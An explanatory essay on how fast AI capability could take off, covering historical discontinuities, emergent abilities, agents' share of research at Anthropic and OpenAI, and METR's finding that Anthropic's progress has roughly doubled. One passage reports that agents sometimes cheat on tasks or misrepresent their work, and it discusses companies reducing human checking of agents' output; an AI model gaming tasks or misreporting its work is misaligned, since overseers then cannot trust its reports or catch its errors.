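Waiting for clearer evidence could leave too little time to respond. Li and colleagues studied a version of Chan and colleagues' model in which improvements arrive at random times. To have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion, a response that takes a year to prepare has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues' schedule starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to begin preparing. The calculation doesn't include a minimum length for each round of improvement, and adding one would allow more time.

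The takeoff in Ord's phases is gradual in that capability rises through many similar rounds, but fast in that a round that once took a year eventually takes a month. How long it lasts depends on the length of the rounds, the gain from each one and the total improvement needed. If superintelligence requires a 1,000-fold improvement over human-level AI, and each round doubles capability, it takes about ten rounds. That is ten months with one-month rounds and ten years with one-year rounds.

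A minimum round length doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because each round could bring very large gains. In the most extreme of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, AI goes from human-level to superintelligence in less than six months, even though each improvement takes six months to feed back into research. A takeoff lasting minutes to days, which is what Bostrom means by fast, would have to take less time than a single training run. It would need either enormous gains from quick changes to tools and post-training, or one new model that was far ahead of the last.

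## Could capability jump suddenly while its inputs grow smoothly?

A new model could be far ahead of the last one even if its developer has added chips and researchers at a steady pace. Researchers call such a jump a discontinuity, and AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. If the next record, set five years later, is 800, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

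Davidson points out that takeoff could be fully continuous and still last less than a year. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and by the usual rules for scaling language models, a model three times larger needs about ten times the training compute. The gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them may be no larger than that tenfold increase in compute. If effective compute in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year, AI would cross a tenfold gap in a year. At a hundredfold a year, which Davidson considers possible, it would take six months. His own best guess is a 10,000-fold gap, which would take two years even at a hundredfold a year.

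The distinction matters because a continuous rise passes through every level of capability, so people could test the weaker systems first, even if each one was the best in the world for only a few weeks. A discontinuity skips some of those levels, leaving no systems at them to test.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put explosive energy per unit of weight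 about 7,000 years ahead.

The 32% is at best an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A Prior for Technological Discontinuities* reports a separate count of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a big discontinuity. It offers a guess that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which makes 4 in 50, or 8%, and adds that even this is probably too high.

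AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 13 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of the largest ship. It found them in only two of six measures closer to a product's whole purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day, and none of those jumps was as long as a century. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly one in energy per dollar. Six measures is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve.

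Two of the case studies were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years' progress. They covered the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular in image recognition.

Ten years is a very high threshold for AI, though. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 60 billion. An algorithm that suddenly made training a thousand times more efficient would put AI less than three years ahead of its trend, so it wouldn't count as a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts' results are a good reason to doubt that AI will jump ahead by a century. They provide much less evidence about a jump of two or three years, which could be most of a takeoff.

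### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is human evolution. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he guessed that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology, but they have less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change in design must have brought a large gain across many kinds of task at once. AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

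Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait that isn't being selected for can change very quickly when something else changes. But AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so they would pick up the easy gains along the way, leaving no large gain to arrive all at once.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it shows that evolution was a different case without showing that AI's path will be smooth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of Christiano's reply, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at building up culture very likely existed, since humans evolved. The more central question is whether AI developers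 would overlook equally simple changes to AI.

Developers generally have strong reasons not to overlook improvements, since a company that finds one can sell the result. AI Impacts' finding about product features supports this. But developers do miss some improvements. The transformer, for example, came seven years after modern deep learning arrived. Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison, so the question depends on evidence about AI itself.

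### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Some of that evidence seemed to favour jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 examples. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite another study that tested models on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (learned weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

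Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. An addition usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
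|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that improves steadily at addition seems to learn it suddenly when a graph counts only fully correct answers. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the curves became much smoother. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that any pass mark can create such a jump. If a hidden score rises smoothly with a model's size and the test records only whether it passes a threshold, the recorded result goes straight from 0 to 1.

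Berti and colleagues aren't convinced that this explains everything, because partial credit can be a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model gives 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had also found a few tasks, including French–English translation, where performance jumped even with partial credit. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves accepted that some discontinuities could be real.

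Later experiments found that some sudden changes are real, but that the model size at which they happen depends on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 to 250 copies of a model at each size on synthetic tasks such as counting, varying only the random starting weights. Near the size where an ability first appeared, some copies learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a graph with only one copy at each size could show either a sudden jump or a gradual rise. The split between success and failure remained when they used continuous scores.

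In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked when models first became able to do simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, across ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. New attention patterns, which control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction, appeared at the same time. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it immediately gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, although these models are tiny by today's standards.

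Broader measures look smoother. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, studied two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling many families of models could hide jumps within each family, and a study of just three models did find a jump on one of the same benchmarks, even with continuous scoring. But *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that several well-known jumps became smooth S-shaped curves once enough models were plotted. Its method could often forecast where the curve would steepen, using only models that scored barely better than guessing.

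AI research needs many skills. If they each arrive suddenly but at different times, overall ability still rises fairly smoothly, so a jump in one skill is weak evidence that overall ability will jump.

The argument about scoring is only partly reassuring, because a lot of real work is pass or fail. One fatal bug stops a training program from running, and a single false step invalidates a proof. Partial credit would help forecasters see a change coming, but users could still find one version of a model useless and the next one useful.

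### A new kind of algorithm

All of this evidence comes from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a jump because he thinks a different kind of algorithm will replace them. He doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence. As evidence that a better algorithm exists, he points to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah.

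Byrnes guesses that once this algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence will be 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run. Training from scratch to human level might need just one gaming graphics card, a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Takeoff would then be sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

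He expects so little warning because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models became useful early by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player but very little more to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI might similarly look worse than existing language models, and attract little attention or money, until it was almost at human level.

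One reply to Byrnes's post objects that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that core took many years of research to develop. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation or with existing language models, which would make it useful sooner and takeoff smoother.

Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove and lets an AI become impressive but not superintelligent. He can't see what that would be. For language models, it has largely been data and computing power, and he thinks a brain-like algorithm would need far less of both. His argument is coherent, but all his numbers are guesses. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that a poor version needs only small improvements to become an excellent one. Other mammals also have a cortex, and they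 are nowhere near human ability.

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm despite the enormous rewards. He replies that people sometimes miss simple and profitable ideas for many years, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He doubts that language models will find the algorithm before people do, because he expects them to remain helpful tools rather than become independent researchers. If he is wrong, the discovery would be one more step in the automation of AI research, though possibly a big one.

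A new algorithm would not have to wait for chips, which would make a sudden jump more likely. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have huge data centres, so any leading company willing to bet on a new algorithm could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain. But Alexander expects companies to leave new algorithms alone until language models stop improving with scale, and then to carry on from the same point at about the same rate. This forecast is reasonable for an algorithm that a large company adopts because it needs one. It wouldn't apply if a small group found something much better while language models were still improving.

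### One missing ability

Capability might jump without a whole new algorithm. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so an agent that spends a month on a project can keep notes, but its weights stay the same and it doesn't become more skilled the way a new employee would. If developers solved this problem, known as continual learning, agents might become capable of many jobs at about the same time, and copies could share what each had learned.

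Suppose a task needs five abilities, and an AI has a 95% chance of success at four of them but only 10% at the fifth. It completes the task 8% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.1). If the fifth ability improves to 95%, it completes the task 77% of the time. Its success rate also rises by the same factor on every other task that was limited by that ability.

But the jump is only as sudden as the improvement in the missing ability. If that ability stays at 50% for a year, the AI completes the task 41% of the time for that year. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about language models that direct their own learning. The commenter worries that they could improve rapidly with little warning, but hopes that they will "learn badly before they learn well". This hope seems reasonable, because crude versions already exist, such as agents that look things up in their own stored notes.

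Continual learning would also make jumps harder to detect. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test but work it out later, after its developers had assessed what it could do.

### A workforce waiting for reliability

Even if ability rises smoothly, the amount of work AI does could jump, because the chips to run an enormous workforce already exist. Chan and colleagues get their estimate of 20 million AI researchers by dividing OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The second figure is less certain, since an expert-level agent might think for much longer than the agents the figure is based on. But even ten times as many tokens per researcher-day would leave a workforce of 2 million.

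Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. A company could put millions of agents to work as soon as it trusted them and was willing to divert chips from other uses to run them.

Trust is the obstacle, because somebody has to check work that is often wrong. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers who spend eight hours a day checking what agents produce, and checking one agent's daily output takes an hour. The company can then use 40,000 agents, a tiny fraction of the 20 million it could run. If agents become reliable enough to need only spot checks, that number rises quickly:

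| Share of agents' work that people check | Agents the company can use |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 |
| 10% | 400,000 |
| 1% | 4 million |
| 0.2% | 20 million |

The workforce grows 500-fold in this example without any new chips. The speed of that growth depends on how fast the need for checking falls. If it halves every six months, the growth takes about four and a half years, and if it halves every two months, about a year and a half. The growth is continuous in both cases, but it would be a true jump if the company stopped checking all at once, perhaps because a rival had done so or because it had decided to let other AIs do the checking. Having 500 times as many agents wouldn't make research 500 times faster, since they would still share the same chips for experiments.

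A single threshold is also unlikely, because agents are much more reliable at some tasks than at others. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that agents sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. A company might stop checking how agents monitor training runs long before it lets them choose experiments. It would then hand over one kind of task at a time, and each handover would add only as much labour as that kind of task can use.

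When agents take over research tasks step by step, human labour is freed more evenly than research speeds up. Suppose every task is essential and agents do their share instantly. Research is then twice as fast when agents do half of the tasks, ten times as fast when they do 90%, and 100 times as fast when they do 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds far more speed than all the earlier progress. If those last tasks are hard for unrelated reasons, agents will probably take them over one by one, and research will speed up gradually. If most of them require the same missing ability, such as learning on the job, agents could take them over almost together.

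## How much AI research can agents do today?

Agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies and complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours. They are weaker at choosing which problems to work on and can judge their own results poorly. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell agents, decide what to publish and use their own models to score some of the agents' work. Outside tests are more independent but cover fewer kinds of work.

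### Code and research work at Anthropic

Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged (added to its shared codebase) to Claude. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company put the share at over 90% for September, though it may have counted differently.

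In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The filing's figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months, and it's very unlikely that research sped up nearly that much.

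Some of this code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so they didn't free up four years of an engineer's time for research.

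Anthropic's more informative measure counts tasks instead of lines of code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). For example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The measure weights each task by how long it would take a person, so one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks.

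The rise from 1% to 26% may be steeper than the underlying change in ability, because a task counts only once Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of a typical task grew from 40% to 60%, the task would go from not counting at all to counting in full. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and a model might overlook the same mistakes when rating work as when doing it. Outsiders can't easily check the number. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

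### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups these tasks by how long they would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

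Success varied even more with the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. A likely reason is that a failing run often leaves clear signs, such as an error message or a sudden jump in a graph, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

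Part of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. If agents succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely in seven months, and some evidence suggests the tasks got harder instead. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If that continued, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

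OpenAI also explained in September that it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out probably favours the agents, because unclear outcomes are more common in exploratory research than in bug fixing. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so they may not have the same bias.

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even in October, agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks of that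 length.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research activity. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were also doing much more monitoring and technical support, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

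### How long a task can agents handle?

METR's time horizon is an outside measure of the same ability, based on a fixed set of mostly software tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks to the set. Across all the models tested, the 50% time horizon doubled about every 197 days. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. At the 131-day rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

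A commentary on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, found an even shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025. That pace might not apply to other kinds of work, since METR mainly tests coding, which AI companies put disproportionate effort into. Anthropic's models don't show growth accelerating. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

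The 12-hour figure may also be too high. METR can't time every task precisely, and timing errors can inflate the strongest models' results. If a task listed at 16 hours really takes a skilled person five, a model that completes it gets too much credit. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce 12 hours to a little over eight, and a 60% cut to about five. At one doubling every 131 days, even the larger cut equals only about six months of progress, so it wouldn't overturn the long-run trend. But it could affect estimates of the most recent pace, which depend on a few strong models.

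A few tasks can also greatly affect a model's result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on one group of AI research tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate.

By spring 2026, the strongest models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. The 131-day doubling time therefore covers models only up to about the start of 2026. Building longer tasks is slow and expensive, partly because someone has to measure how long they take a skilled person.

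### Running experiments and choosing goals

Agents do best when a person has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so this doesn't mean Claude could make real training runs 52 times faster.

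Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models also gave agents a score to improve. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between a weak supervisor and a stronger model trained on fully correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, but they worked 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and the computing cost about $18,000.

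Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only what had happened before the detour, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is more meaningful than the 64%, because the test included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

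Agents have also become good at reproducing published research. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model a paper's code and data, and the model has to reproduce the paper's results by running the code. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a research question or method, because both come from the paper.

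Open-ended work is harder to score. Anthropic tracks how often Claude succeeds on problems with no clear specification, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions, and success meant doing what the user asked without needing corrections, so a session with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success.

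Even in open-ended sessions, a person has decided that the problem is worth solving. Anthropic still considers Claude far behind people at choosing goals, and it thinks people are, for now, better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Some signs suggest that AI can do this part of research too. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference.

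### Why agents are good at some research and bad at the rest

Quick checks explain much of the difference. An agent that is speeding up a program can make a change, time it and try again within minutes. It discards the changes that don't help, even if that is most of them. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check. A research question such as why a model behaves strangely has no automatic score, so the agent has to judge whether an explanation is convincing.

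Some problems may also be harder to solve in small steps, even when a computer can measure the result. Many small improvements can often make a slow program fast, but a new training method may depend on an idea that small changes don't lead to. Each attempt at a new method also takes longer and costs more to test.

Agents judge their own work poorly, which makes open-ended research harder still. An agent that overstates a weak result may build on it instead of trying something else. OpenAI researchers complained in interviews about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Mistakes get through in mathematics too. OpenAI published a batch of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language that a computer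 checks line by line, but no similar check exists for the claim that a training method will keep working in larger models.

Agents may already be getting better at producing ideas. The interviewed researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are only impressions from inside one company, but they concern models it built and released.

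### Why finished tasks don't mean equally faster research

An agent can complete many tasks and still save people little time, because they have to explain the tasks and check the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Delegating it takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes another 30. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. With OpenAI's success rates, the average time the researcher spends is:

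| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time |
|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks in March) | 3.1 hours |
| 25% (serving code) | 3 hours |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks in October) | 2.4 hours |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.4 hours |

In this example, delegation wasted a little of the researcher's time in March and saved about a fifth of that time in October. The saving would be larger if failed attempts were partly useful, and smaller if the researcher missed mistakes that caused trouble later.

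*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025), the best-known study in which AI tools failed to help, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

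In its progress report, METR concluded from a follow-up study that more recent models no longer slow developers down but speed them up materially. The true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to make the work much faster. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who runs three agents for an hour on different tasks can finish all three in that hour, yet each task is recorded as taking an hour. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for other methods.

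The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, and the company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) similarly concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them and METR's own research on how badly people judge such things.

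A more revealing OpenAI survey asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who believed in a fourfold gain should have been willing to give up 75%. The comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical and losing colleagues also means losing their ideas and knowledge.

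The hours agents work would suggest a far bigger gain if each were worth as much as an hour of a person's time, but OpenAI's researchers evidently value them far less. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which at equal value would have made its research staff nearly seven times as large in effect.

The share of code that AI writes is misleading for a similar reason. If AI wrote 90% of the code and every line were equally valuable, engineers would produce ten times as much useful code as they wrote themselves. But in October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. Programming is also only part of research. If a researcher spends 40% of the week on it and agents make that part ten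 times faster, the week's work takes 64% as long as before.

As agents speed up the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the slower ones. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, and code review has become a bottleneck. The company has started to automate review too, with a Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

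## Has AI already made AI progress faster?

AI has probably already made AI progress faster, at least at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. This is better evidence than a count of finished tasks because it measures the models that the research produces. But outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

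### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

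The most valuable data were probably the scores of unreleased models, because a graph of public releases shows new models late and leaves out those never released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the assessment includes the dates when models became available to most employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

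METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR settled on roughly twofold for well-specified tasks but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentions some disagreement within the team.

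When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its trend a better guide to real ability. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, while the second would leave it about the same. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies.

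The unreleased models rule out the explanation that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. The unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), to 1.9.

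### How much of the increase is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the rise in late 2025. Both could be true, because something else could have started the acceleration and AI could have kept it going.

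If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure from METR's estimates.

This speed-up comes mostly from AI that helps people do research. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

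Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said it was removing details that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to check the 80% figure. The published scores show that the index rose faster but give very little evidence of why.

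Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It was right to disclose this, but the judgement of an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is a poor substitute for evidence that anyone can check.

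Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This matters for identifying the cause of faster progress, because a company could speed up by moving chips from safety work to capabilities experiments, without any help from AI and without its training runs growing any faster. There's no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the public assessment can't rule it out.

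### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

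In an August 2026 risk report on its models, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its models had scored close to the maximum on its best task-based tests.

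The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concludes that the public report understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani note. In its May review of the February risk report, METR had raised a related objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

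The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was technically defensible, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2, but it still gave the public the wrong impression. By early November, Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the policy and METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

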